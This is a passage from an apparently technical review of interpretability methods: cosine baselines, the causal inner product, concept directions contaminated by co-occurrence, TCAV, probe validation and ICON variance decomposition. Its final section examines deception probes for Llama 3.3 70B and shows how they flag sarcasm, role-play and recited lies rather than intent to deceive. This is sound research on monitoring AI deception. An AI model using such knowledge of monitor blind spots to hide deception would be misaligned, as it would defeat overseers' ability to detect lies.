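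*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) argues that cosines are meaningful when training itself holds the vectors at length 1, because stretching the space would then break that constraint. CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, is trained this way. The proof has a gap when there are few vectors. Two perpendicular vectors at 45 degrees to the axes can both keep length 1 under a stretch that raises their cosine from 0 to 0.5. With many varied vectors, however, only rotations and reflections keep every length at 1, and those preserve angles. Bouhsine concedes that rescaling vectors to length 1 after training does not help. This usually applies to concept directions from the middle of a language model, because nothing in training compares them by angle.

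### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues proposed choosing the inner product by what the words mean. A language model turns a context $x$ into a final vector $\lambda(x)$ and has a fixed output vector $\gamma(y)$ for each word $y$. The probability of the next word is

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y)\big)$$

Multiplying every output vector by an invertible matrix and every context vector by that matrix's inverse transpose leaves these probabilities unchanged. The training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it does not determine an inner product.

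A causal inner product is defined as any inner product that puts causally separable concepts at right angles. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed.

To find one, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing whether it is French gives no information about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption concerns the word list, not running text, where the two may well be correlated. It leads to

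$$\langle u, v \rangle_C = u^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,v$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance of the output vectors across the vocabulary. Using this formula is equivalent to whitening the output vectors and then taking ordinary inner products. The requirement leaves one free scale factor per dimension, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 without having a principle for doing so.

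The two-dimensional example shows how much the formula changes. Suppose every word vector is $x\,v_A + y\,v_B$, where $x$ and $y$ are uncorrelated across the vocabulary and have variance 1. The covariance is then $VV^{\top}$, and

$$v_A^{\top}(VV^{\top})^{-1}v_B = 0$$

The original cosine of 0.8 doesn't affect the result, since any other starting angle would also have given 0. If $x$ and $y$ had a correlation of 0.5, the whitened cosine would be −0.5, again for any starting angle. In this case the result depends only on how the vocabulary combines the two concepts, not on how the network arranged their directions.

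The main test used the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model and 27 concepts, each defined by 4 to 63 word pairs such as "accept" and "accepts". The direction for a concept was the average difference between the output vectors of the two words in each pair. Most of the directions were nearly perpendicular to each other under the causal inner product. The exceptions fell into groups, mainly among the verb forms and among the language pairs.

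Part of that block structure follows arithmetically from concepts sharing an endpoint. English-to-French ends at French, where French-to-German begins. If the three languages had perpendicular components $E$, $F$ and $G$ of equal length, the cosine between $F - E$ and $G - F$ would be −0.5. Many of the verb concepts also share an endpoint.

Comparing the ordinary inner product with the causal one on the same vectors is more informative. Park and colleagues were surprised that the ordinary inner product also made most separable concepts nearly perpendicular in LLaMA-2. It did worse in places, for instance by giving the direction from frequent to infrequent words a large overlap with many separable concepts. In Gemma-2B, only the causal inner product gave cosines with a sensible pattern. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) also found whitening useful,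 because a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions, produced no coherent features from the output vectors without it.

Park and colleagues also added $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}v$, where $v$ is the male-to-female direction, to the final vector for prompts such as "Long live the". The odds of "queen" over "king" rose, while the odds of "King" over "king" stayed the same. Because the model's last step is linear, the change in log-odds is exactly the causal inner product of $v$ with the difference between the two word vectors. The intervention therefore measures the same overlaps again, one word pair at a time, and doesn't provide separate behavioural evidence.

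### Joy, sadness and toasters

A follow-up by Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the method to hierarchies. In Gemma-2B, the vector for "animal" was at right angles to the vector from "animal" to "mammal". The vectors for categories such as mammal, bird and fish formed the corners of a polytope, a many-dimensional version of a polygon.

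Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ran the same code on word lists that should not give the same result. One list grouped emotion words under headings such as joy, sadness and anger. Another had five categories of roughly a hundred unrelated words each, one starting with toaster, penguin, jelly, cactus and submarine. Joy and sadness came out nearly perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. The categories of unrelated words were just as perpendicular as the animals and also formed polytopes. So did categories built from random, untrained output vectors.

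In the simplest case, a model has at least as many dimensions as words, and whitening makes all the word vectors practically perpendicular and equally long. With six words, *a* to *f*, we could call *a*, *b* and *c* "bleggs" and let the blegg vector be their average. If each word vector has length 1, the blegg vector's inner product with *a* and its squared length are both 1/3, so it is at right angles to the step from "blegg" to *a*. The same would be true of any other grouping. Gemma-2B has far more words than its 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make them all perpendicular. But random vectors in that many dimensions are already nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of only 0.022.

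Park's group replied by email that joy and sadness are causally separable, since some contexts make words for both more likely, so their metric should not give them opposite directions. That is a fair reading of the definition. It also means that two concepts at a right angle under this metric can vary independently but may still be related in meaning. Golechha and colleagues were still concerned about steering, because subtracting a joy vector would then not add sadness.

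Causal separability does not explain the toasters. The group responded to that part of the objection in the same exchange by sharing updated results with better shuffled controls on WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, presented at a conference, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) compared the cosines with the distances between the same concepts in WordNet and with the cosines of shuffled vectors. It is much harder to match a whole pattern of large and small cosines to an outside measure than to find right angles.

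*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses a stricter control. It predicts a Gram matrix for small trees from WordNet and compares it with the matrices from Gemma and from word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from neighbouring words. One baseline shuffles concepts across the whole vocabulary. The other shuffles them only within a tree, which keeps every vector and pairwise cosine but puts them in the wrong positions. The paper traces the hierarchy to word co-occurrence, so a pattern can pass good controls and still come from which words appear together.

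### Does the choice of whitening matter?

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal tested whether the particular axes of the causal inner product carry useful information in *Concepts Whisper* (May 2026). They tried to map concepts between languages by rotating one language's vectors onto the other's, with and without whitening them first. As a control, they built fake whitenings that stretched the space by the same amounts as the real one, but along random axes.

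Across 17 models and four language pairs, real whitening beat plain rotation 50.3% of the time and fake whitening beat it 51.0% of the time. A win rate of about 50% means real whitening gave no benefit for the fake version to reproduce. This weakens Acharya and colleagues' conclusion that any benefit comes from damping the high-variance directions, whatever those directions mean. The result is a good reason not to use whitening for this task, but a weaker argument against the metric in general.

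Acharya and colleagues' other main finding fits the theory of Park and colleagues fairly well. Concept directions taken from output vectors lay mostly along the high-variance axes of the vocabulary, while those taken from activations lay mostly along the low-variance ones. In the theory, the activation-side direction is $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}v$, and multiplying by an inverse covariance shrinks the high-variance part and enlarges the rest. The activation directions leaned toward the low-variance axes in all 17 models when compared with an even spread. But random directions also lean that way, which makes them a better baseline, and the concept directions leaned further than matched random ones in only 13 models.

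### Near-zero cosines and shared means

The usual baseline for chance is $1/\sqrt{d}$, the typical cosine of two random directions in $d$ dimensions. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), which compares steering vectors from text with ones from images, counts a cosine as above chance if it exceeds $2/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.031 in 4,096 dimensions.

This baseline assumes that random directions are equally likely to point anywhere, but activations vary much more along some axes than others. Suppose ten of the 4,096 axes hold half the variance. Two unrelated activations, with the mean removed, then have a typical cosine of about 0.16, ten times the textbook value. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) shows how much a better baseline can matter. Clusters of token representations had seemed hundreds of times better separated than shuffled groupings,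 but the separation of random point clouds with the same covariance was within a factor of 1.1 to 1.75 of theirs.

A mean shared by all activations has a larger effect. If two activations are $\mu + e_1$ and $\mu + e_2$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ have equal length and all three parts are perpendicular, their cosine is

$$\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2 + \|e\|^2}$$

When the shared mean is about 4.4 times as long as the individual parts, the cosine between two otherwise unrelated directions is 0.95. *The False Resonance* (2026) reports cosines of 0.92 to 0.98 between random pairs of recordings in a model meant to represent vocal emotion. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found a milder case among the centres of activation clusters, where the average cosine was 0.36 in the language model Pythia and 0.30 in the vision model DINOv2. Subtracting the mean reduced both averages to almost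 exactly zero.

The difference of means removes a constant offset, as *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* points out. It does not remove anything that appears on only one side of the contrast. If every "with the trait" prompt uses the same template and the comparison prompts don't, the template ends up in every trait vector and makes unrelated traits look similar. *HYPERSTEER* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025), which trains a network to write steering vectors from descriptions, attributes some of the similarity between vectors for different concepts to shared prompt templates.

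Subtracting the average from a set of vectors can also create a pattern. Abrahao shows that if $K$ centred vectors have equal lengths, their average pairwise cosine must be exactly $-1/(K-1)$, because centred vectors add up to zero. Three such vectors always form a triangle, with cosines of −0.5 between them, whatever concepts they represent. Abrahao withdrew some of his earlier claims for this reason.

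*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) reports that the directions for "angry" and "happy" in a speech model had a cosine of +0.69, which fell to −0.56 after the removal of a direction shared by four emotions. The negative value may partly reflect the removal itself rather than an opposition between the two emotions. Three of the four emotions lay close to the shared direction, and the reported overlaps imply that what was left of those three had to have an average cosine of about −0.4. Removing the shared direction also stopped the "angry" vector from making the speech sound angry, so the shared part contributed to that effect. It is therefore hard to say that either cosine is the true measure of how related the two emotions are.

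### Choosing a comparison

The cosine between two directions shows, without any baseline, how much cross-talk there will be between their projection scores in those coordinates. To judge how related the concepts themselves are, researchers need cosines from the same layer, obtained by the same procedure, and a null comparison that preserves everything except the relationship being tested.

| Claim | Null comparison |
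|---|---|
| Two directions are closer than chance | Random directions with the covariance of the activations, centred in the same way |
| Two concepts are related | The same procedure with shuffled labels or made-up categories |
| Concepts form a hierarchy | The same vectors in the wrong places in the tree |
| One inner product is better than another | The same amounts of stretching along random axes |
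| Two concepts are distinct | Two estimates of one concept, each from half of the examples |

The last comparison matters because noise pulls cosines toward zero. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, two estimates of the same vector from random halves of the data usually had a cosine of at least 0.91, but the cosine was between 0.45 and 0.84 for two models' emotion and spatial image vectors. A cosine of 0.4 between two vectors that noisy would not show that they represent different concepts. Llama's −0.11 for the two kinds of sycophancy is therefore good evidence of separate directions only if estimates of each vector from different halves of the data have a high cosine. Gemma's 0.84 is surprising only if the cosines between unrelated traits, measured with the same prompts, are much lower.

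## What do probes and attributions report when concepts occur together?

The estimated "beard" direction included half of the necktie direction because neckties were 50 percentage points more common on bearded faces than on others. A short formula gives the size of this error for any two concepts and shows which kinds of extra data would help reduce it.

### How much of the second concept gets in

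Let concepts A and B each have strength 1 when present and 0 when absent, and let everything else be equally common with and without A. The difference of means is then

$$\Delta\mu = v_A + D\,v_B \qquad\qquad D = P(B \mid A) - P(B \mid \text{not } A)$$

If 85% of the examples of A also contain B, compared with 15% of the other examples, $D$ is 0.7. If the true directions are at right angles, the estimated A direction has length $\sqrt{1 + 0.49} = 1.22$, so its cosine with $v_B$ is $0.7/1.22 = 0.57$. An input that contains only B scores 0.57 on the estimated A direction, while an input that contains only A scores 0.82.

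Collecting more examples of the same kind gives a more precise estimate of the wrong vector without reducing $D$. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), the difference of means needed only two items to reach 89% of its eventual alignment and eight to reach 97%, so a direction can look stable after a few examples and still be contaminated.

More generally, $D$ is the difference in B's average strength between the two groups. If B has strength 3 when present, $D$ rises to 2.1 and the estimate's cosine with $v_B$ rises to 0.90. The estimated direction for a weak concept that usually occurs with a strong one may therefore consist mostly of the strong one. Small contributions also add up. Ten co-occurring concepts with perpendicular directions and $D = 0.3$ each turn the estimate 44 degrees away from $v_A$, although its cosine with any one of their directions is only 0.22.

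The leak is usually larger in one direction than the other. Suppose half the photographs in a collection show men, 5% show a necktie, and only men wear neckties. Everyone with a necktie is a man, compared with 47% of the people without one, so the "necktie" estimate contains 0.53 of the "man" direction. But only 10% of the men wear neckties, so the "man" estimate contains 0.1 of the "necktie" direction.

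### Crossing the two concepts

The remedy is to collect all four combinations: both concepts, A alone, B alone and neither. Call the average activations of these groups $\mu_{AB}$, $\mu_A$, $\mu_B$ and $\mu_0$. Then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_{AB} - \mu_B) + (\mu_A - \mu_0)\big] = v_A$$

B cancels because both groups in the first subtraction contain it and neither group in the second does. The groups can differ in size as long as the researcher averages within each group before subtracting.

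*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) applies this design to language models, crossing whether an answer is correct with whether the model judges it to be correct. Comparing only correct answers judged correct with wrong answers judged wrong gives the sum of the correctness and judgement directions. The crossed contrasts separate the two directions and cancel an interaction term, which the paper defines as an extra vector added when correctness and judgement agree and subtracted when they disagree.

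Crossing makes the estimate less precise when some combinations are rare. In a sample of 1,000 with both concepts at 50% and $D = 0.7$, two of the four combinations have 425 examples each and the other two have 75 each. The variance of the crossed estimate is then 1.96 times that of the plain difference of means, which equals the variance inflation factor for a correlation of 0.7. Collecting 250 examples of each combination removes this increase.

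A concept's direction can still be found when one group is empty. If no woman in the collection wears a necktie, comparing men who wear one with men who don't gives the necktie direction, provided that the additive model holds. But three groups are not enough to check for an interaction, and if A and B always appear together, no comparison can separate them.

### Red triangles and TCAV

Nicolson and colleagues studied co-occurring concepts using Elements, a collection of generated images in which they control the colour, shape and texture of every object. They trained one network on each of three versions. In the first, all combinations were equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red. In the third, red and triangle always occurred together. The cosine between the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association in the first version and a small one in the second.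 In the third, it was nearly as high as the cosine between two separately trained CAVs for the same concept.

They then computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles". In the first version, only "striped" and "triangle" scored high across several layers. In the second, "red" did too, although colour has nothing to do with the class.

TCAV is sensitive to contamination because it counts only whether the class output rises for each image, not by how much. Let $g$ be the gradient of the class output with respect to the activation. If the CAV is $v_{\text{red}} + D\,v_{\text{triangle}}$, the output changes at the rate

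$$g \cdot v_{\text{red}} + D\,(g \cdot v_{\text{triangle}})$$

If the first product is −0.1 and the second is 1 on every image, the correct score for "red" is 0, but any $D$ above 0.1 raises it to 1, the maximum. The usual significance test, which compares the score with those of CAVs trained on random images, won't detect this error because the contamination is consistent.

Nicolson and colleagues consider it unlikely that the network used redness, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images of striped triangles. That shows the network did not need redness, but it could still have treated red as extra evidence for a triangle, since red would have been a reliable cue in its training data. Showing the network a striped red square would test this more directly. The experiment also changed the training data and the CAVs together, so it doesn't show whether the overlap arose in the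 network or only in the CAVs.

The same ambiguity applies to concepts that exclude each other. Nicolson and colleagues often found negative cosines between colours and inferred that the network stores "not blue" as part of "red". The contamination formula predicts somewhat negative cosines even if the network doesn't store "not blue" this way. With one object per image and three equally common colours, $D$ for blue among red examples is −0.5. It would be closer to zero in Elements, where an image contains several objects.

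Nicolson and colleagues also tried CAVs on a network trained to detect melanoma, using clinical concepts such as regular and irregular blood-vessel patterns. With random skin images as negative examples, the CAVs were only 50–65% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Using images labelled "absent" as negatives raised this to 60–75%, but then the most similar CAVs often belonged to opposite concepts. The CAV for regular vessels had a positive cosine only with the one for irregular vessels (0.11), probably because both used the same negative images. If two directions are computed by subtracting the same negative mean from each concept's mean, and all three means are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the directions is 0.5.

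The TCAV scores nevertheless looked medically sensible with either set of negatives. Irregular features scored high for malignant lesions, and many scores agreed across layers. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of clinical CAVs could give meaningful scores, so plausible scores are weak evidence that the CAVs behind them are right. Attributions to individual input features have a related problem with suppressor variables. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) reduce this problem in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* by converting local weights into patterns.

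### Forcing the directions apart

Another approach is to keep the existing data and push the estimated directions apart. Erogullari and colleagues fit all the CAVs together and add a penalty for overlap:

$$L = L_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha\,\|G - I\|_F^2$$

The first term measures how well each CAV fits its own labels. The second adds up the squared differences between the CAVs' Gram matrix and the identity matrix, so it is zero when all the CAVs are at right angles. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two.

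On CelebA's 40 facial attributes, this penalty made the CAVs nearly perpendicular with only a small loss in average AUROC. With one image classifier, penalty weights $\alpha$ between 0.0001 and 1 gave perpendicular CAVs and a slightly higher AUROC than no penalty. Much larger values made the AUROC collapse, because almost any set of perpendicular directions then satisfied the objective.

"Pale skin" gained the most AUROC, "young" lost the most, and "black hair" hardly changed. Unequal contamination may explain part of this variation. In the necktie example, the estimates for "necktie" and "man" are 28 and 6 degrees from their true directions. Rotating both by the same amount until they are perpendicular leaves each 11 degrees off, which improves the estimate for the rarer concept, "necktie", and worsens the one for "man". Pale skin is much rarer than youth in CelebA, which fits this explanation,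 though Erogullari and colleagues did not test it.

AUROC is also a doubtful measure of success here, because the test photographs contain the same co-occurrences as the training photographs. A necktie direction that partly detects men ranks these photographs better than it would if neckties were equally common among men and women. A concept's AUROC can therefore fall because its direction responds less to other concepts.

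Changing the model's activations is a more informative test. Erogullari and colleagues added the original necktie CAV to the internal code of an image generator, and the edited faces gained moustaches and eyeglasses along with neckties. The orthogonalised CAV added the necktie with much less change to anything else. This evidence consists of example images, but the team also ran a controlled experiment whose numerical results show where the contamination came from.

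They printed a timestamp on 40% of the photographs of blond people and on 0.5% of the others, then trained a network to recognise blond hair. They also placed a white box on half of the photographs with a timestamp and on 10% of those without one. The timestamp CAV is a difference of means, so it should contain 0.4 of the "box" direction. If about 15% of the faces are blond, then 93% of the photographs with a timestamp show blond people, compared with 10% of the rest, so the CAV should also contain 0.84 of the "blond" direction.

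As expected, removing that CAV from the activations damaged the network's ability to recognise blond hair. Accuracy improved slightly on photographs with a timestamp but fell substantially on those without one. With the orthogonalised CAV, the network did well on both.

The penalty works well when the true directions are perpendicular. But it makes the estimated directions perpendicular in either case, so perpendicular estimates are not evidence that the true directions are. If the network has learned overlapping directions for beards and moustaches, forcing their CAVs to be perpendicular makes at least one of them wrong.

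### Probes that never saw the concept

Researchers usually judge a probe by its accuracy on held-out examples. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how informative this accuracy is by training a second probe for each of 148 kinds of object, without using any pictures of the object. For "horse", they first trained an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without. They then collected 50 horseless pictures that this probe had misclassified as containing horses, and trained the second probe to tell these from other horseless pictures.

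The second kind of probe averaged 74% accuracy on real test images, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The mean cosine between the two was 0.62, while the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which appear in similar rooms, had a cosine of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues concluded that ordinary probes rely heavily on things that merely accompany the object, such as roads and vegetation for "car".

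The experiment shows that accuracy can't establish what a probe detects, but the high cosine between the two probes is weaker evidence that the first one detects roads and vegetation. The researchers chose the false positives because they scored high on the first probe, so a second probe trained on them will tend to recover the first probe's direction. This would happen even if the first probe were perfect and the horseless pictures scored high only through random noise. Both probes also used the same negative examples, which makes them more similar.

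In a second, more direct test, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues kept the objects in the test pictures but replaced the backgrounds with random images. They called the resulting accuracy "hard accuracy". They also computed a segmentation score, the share of the positive evidence for a concept that comes from inside the object's outline. The table shows the results for several kinds of CAV. Translation-invariant CAVs use the same weights at every position in the image.

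| Type of CAV | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Difference of means | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Fitted to object outlines | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Translation-invariant classifier | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Translation-invariant, fitted to outlines | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.23 |

With unfamiliar backgrounds, the ordinary classifier did little better than guessing. Some of that drop may come from the pasted images looking unnatural, which would affect any probe. But the CAVs fitted to object outlines lost much less accuracy, so the background probably explains much of the difference.

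The third measure, augmentation robustness, is 1 minus the average absolute cosine between the CAV and the change in activations when the researchers alter a picture without changing its object. For replaced backgrounds, the ordinary classifier scored 0.94 and the difference of means 0.91. A random direction in 100,000 dimensions would score higher, about 0.997, without detecting anything, so the measure is useful only together with evidence that the CAV detects its concept.

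More training examples improved the accuracy of the classifier CAVs but not that of the difference of means. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues explain this with the example of a misleading feature that appears in 99 of 100 positive examples. The one exception barely moves the average, so the feature remains part of the difference-of-means direction. A classifier can shift its boundary to fit the exception, and it can rely less on the feature as more exceptions appear.

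Correlated concepts do not always affect probes this badly. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that probes identified known concepts about equally well as the correlation between pairs of concepts in the training data rose to 0.5, and less well above that. *PoolBench* (2026), a benchmark for concept probes in language models, masked the words most strongly associated with a likely confounding concept, such as contrast for a probe that detects hedging. Most AUROC scores barely changed, and no concept had a large, systematic drop. This is encouraging for carefully collected passages, but masking individual words does not remove confounds spread across a whole passage.

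### ICON: dividing up the variance

All of these methods score concepts one at a time, or at most adjust their directions afterwards. Rane and colleagues instead ask how much of the variation in a layer belongs to each concept, given all the others. Their method, ICON decomposition, starts from labelled inputs that were not used to train the network. The auditor makes one table, $H$, of the layer's activations and another, $C$, of the concept labels and the outcome the network predicts, then standardises every column to mean 0 and variance 1.

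The first step is partial least squares, a method for finding what two tables have in common. It looks for the weighted sum of activation entries and the weighted sum of concepts that have the largest covariance:

$$\max_{w,\,m}\ \mathrm{Cov}(Hw,\ Cm) \qquad\qquad \|w\| = \|m\| = 1$$

The auditor subtracts from each table the part that its own weighted sum explains, then repeats the search on what is left, and stops when a new pair accounts for less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables. The successive sums $Hw$ are uncorrelated, so their shares of the layer's variance can be added without double counting.

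A combination $Cm$ may mix several concepts, such as sex, income and body-mass index, so the second step divides its share among them. The auditor sorts the concepts by their squared weights in $m$ and enters them one at a time into a regression that predicts $Hw$. Each concept gets only the variance it explains beyond the concepts already entered. A concept's importance is its total across all combinations, and these totals plus the unexplained share add up to 1.

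Including the outcome, here the diagnosis, in the list of concepts changes the scores of the other concepts. A concept that merely correlates with the diagnosis gets a low score if the diagnosis has the larger weight.

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on simulated images, where they could find each concept's true importance by changing it in the program that generated the images. Of 100 concepts, 15 affected the images. Another 60 were irrelevant but correlated with one of those 15. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance given to irrelevant concepts grew by a factor of 8 to 12 for linear probes, but only 1.0 to 1.2 for ICON.

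Total error is scored from 0 (exact) to 1 (complete disagreement). In the two hidden layers examined, ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22, while the best of the seven other methods had errors of 0.52 and 0.39. At the network's single output number, a standard regression measure called partial $R^2$ did slightly better, with an error of 0.14 against ICON's 0.15. ICON also needed less data. It levelled off at about 250 inputs, while partial $R^2$ needed about 5,000 to match it in the last hidden layer.

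The simulation suits ICON in one respect. Each correlated but irrelevant concept was a noisy stand-in for a real one, and the real concepts had accurate labels. When both are on the list, the real one will usually have the stronger connection to the layer, so giving the shared variance to the stronger concept is usually right.

The second test used a skin lesion classifier trained without any images showing a microscope lens. Rane and colleagues added the lens to between 10% and 90% of the melanoma images used for the audit, which raised the lens's correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. The linear probe's score for the lens rose to as much as 12% of its total score across nine artifacts and nine diagnoses. ICON's score for the lens was below 1% in the last two layers in every audit.

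The network reacts to melanoma, and in these audits a melanoma often comes with a lens, so a probe can predict the lens from the network's activations whether or not the network responds to the lens. The probe can therefore be accurate without providing evidence that the network relies on the lens. Rane and colleagues assumed that the lens's true importance in the late layers was zero because the network had never trained on it. This is reasonable, though an unfamiliar object can still disturb a network's activations.

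To test whether ICON also detects a shortcut when there is one, the researchers trained more classifiers on data in which the lens appeared in an increasing share of the melanoma images, up to 90%. ICON's score for the lens in the final outputs rose from about 0 to 43% of the variance explained by the listed concepts and diagnoses. In the hidden layers of the two classifiers that Rane and colleagues examined in detail, the list left about 80% or more of the variance unexplained.

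### Who owns the shared variance?

When two concepts are correlated, some of the variance they explain could belong to either. No calculation on the same data can settle which, so every method needs a rule. Rane and colleagues say this openly and chose theirs to reduce false alarms. They compared it with three standard measures based on $R^2$, the fraction of variance that a regression explains:

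- Marginal $R^2$ is what a concept explains on its own, so every concept gets the full shared part.
- Partial $R^2$ is how much the total falls when the concept is removed, so nobody gets the shared part.
- Shapley $R^2$ averages the concept's contribution over every order in which the concepts could enter the regression.

*Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) gives the Shapley formula for $p$ concepts as

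$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[R^2(S \cup \{i\}) - R^2(S)\big]$$

where $S$ runs over all groups of concepts that exclude $i$. With two concepts, each simply gets half of the shared part, as *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) points out. Averaging over orders was meant to fix an older approach that used a single order, which *Shapley Decomposition of R-Squared in Machine Learning Models* (2019) describes as "first come first serve". ICON goes back to a single order but lets the data choose it.

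The rules are easiest to compare when the layer is one number, such as a network's final output. ICON then finds only one combination, which weights each concept in proportion to its correlation with the output, so the concept with the highest correlation goes first. The table below gives the shares for sex and income, which have a correlation of 0.6, in three invented cases. In the first, the output depends only on sex, with a correlation of 0.8. In the second, it depends on both, with regression coefficients of 0.5 for sex and 0.4 for income. In the third, it depends only on income, again with a correlation of 0.8, but the recorded incomes have a correlation of 0.5 with the true ones.

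| Measure | Only sex used (sex, income) | Both used (sex, income) | Only income used, poorly recorded (sex, income) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal $R^2$ | 0.64, 0.23 | 0.55, 0.49 | 0.23, 0.16 |
| Partial $R^2$ | 0.41, 0 | 0.16, 0.10 | 0.14, 0.07 |
| Shapley $R^2$ | 0.52, 0.12 | 0.35, 0.30 | 0.19, 0.12 |
| ICON | 0.64, 0 | 0.55, 0.10 | 0.23, 0.07 |

ICON is exactly right in the first case. Income should get zero, but marginal $R^2$ gives it 0.23 and Shapley gives it 0.12. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) notes that a variable with a coefficient of zero can still get a positive Shapley share. Partial $R^2$ correctly gives income zero but understates sex, and if the list included a closer proxy for sex, it could make a real shortcut look negligible.

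In the second case, ICON gives sex a share more than five times as large as income's, although the ratio of their coefficients is 5 to 4. The result is also unstable because the two correlations with the output, 0.74 and 0.70, are close. If the data are roughly normal, sampling error would reverse their order in about one in eight audits of 250 inputs. The share for sex would then fall from 0.55 to about 0.16, and income would appear to be the shortcut. Shapley shares would hardly change. The marginal shares have a different fault, since they add up to 1.04, which is more than the total variance.

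All four measures wrongly score sex above income in the third case, because sex predicts true income better than the recorded incomes do. ICON's scores are the most misleading, with a ratio of more than 3 to 1. If income were missing from the list, every measure would give sex 0.23. ICON's rule is therefore likely to fail when the concept the network uses is labeled less accurately than a correlated one, is missing from the list, or is represented in a largely nonlinear way that the method can't detect.

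Statisticians disagree about which rule is best even for ordinary regression. *The Importance of Variable Importance* (Coleman, 2022) compares the Shapley split with another rule, the proportionate value, and recommends such measures for judging a variable's practical effect. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) argues that Shapley values do not solve the problem of correlated variables, partly because they average over regressions that leave out relevant variables. It also argues that when variables are perfectly correlated, the importance of any one of them cannot be estimated, and that a method should report this as unlimited uncertainty. Shapley would split the credit equally between two identical concepts and ICON would give all of it to whichever came first, so neither score would provide any information about the network.

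ICON's rule is still sensible for screening, because it gives the auditor a short list of suspect concepts to test in other ways. Rane and colleagues did this with two networks trained on brain scans. The first predicted binge drinking with 60% accuracy (chance is 50%), and ICON attributed its output mainly to sex. When they retrained it on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3%, which supports ICON's attribution.

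The second network predicted people's ages to within 2.9 years on average. ICON assigned 77% of the variance in its output to true age, less than 1% to the other concepts together, and left about 22% unexplained. A linear probe also ranked employment status, sex and household income highly. The 77% doesn't rule out a shortcut, because if the network used a weaker correlate to estimate age, ICON would attribute that correlate's variance to age.

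Rane and colleagues built test groups in which a suspected concept no longer varied with age. For the six concepts where this was possible, including sex and income, the average error changed by less than 0.07 years, and no change was significant. They also used a more sensitive test to check whether the predictions still tracked a concept after accounting for age and the other suspected concepts. It found small dependencies for scan date, reaction time and frequency of alcohol use, the three concepts that ICON had ranked highest after age. Employment status, the concept the probe had ranked as most suspect, passed this second test. They could not run the first test on it because the youngest age groups contained no retired people.

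## Which readings of language models turned out to reflect something else?

An intention to deceive isn't visible in a language model's answer the way a microscope lens is visible in a skin photograph, so researchers usually tell a model to lie and label what follows as deception. But the same instruction also produces false statements, pretence and often a fictional setting, and a probe may learn to detect any of these instead. Probes for emotions and character traits have a similar problem, because researchers evoke them with stories and role-play.

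### Lies, jokes and recitals

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published two deception probes for Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B. The instructed-pairs probe compares activations for the same factual statements when the model is told to be honest and when it is told to be dishonest. The role-play probe compares answers from characters who have a reason either to lie or to tell the truth.

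Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested whether these probes detect an intention to deceive by using tasks in which the model says something false, or repeats somebody's lie, without trying to deceive anyone. Both probes flagged 87–100% of the answers when the model was sarcastic, played a game of "wrong answers only", made counterfactual statements or recited a line as an actor. They flagged fewer than 36% when it spoke as an alien new to Earth, or when it paraphrased or translated a lie. When it spoke as a medieval peasant, the role-play probe flagged 96% of the answers and the instructed-pairs probe 4%.

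Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes respond to role-play, to false information or to deception as a topic. The recitals and the translations both reuse lies from the role-play data, so the presence of a lie can't explain why the probes flagged the recitals but mostly not the translations. The model plays a character in the recitals, so the probes may be responding to role-play instead. The paraphrases and translations may also score lower because the score is averaged over the whole response, which can include harmless remarks such as "Here's a paraphrased version". The rate for the alien may be low because what it says is true. In the published example, it correctly names Russia as the largest country, while the peasant believes that the eye can see evil spirits.

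Co-occurrence in the training data partly explains this result. An intention to deceive always came with the prospect of a false statement, so $D = 1$ for these two concepts. The vague definition of deception also contributes. Someone looking for false statements would count an alarm on sarcasm as correct, and it is a mistake only for a detector meant to find intentions to deceive.

These tests include only honest examples, so they don't measure how real lies would score in the same settings. If lies scored higher than sarcasm, a higher threshold would separate the two.

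### True answers from a flat-earther

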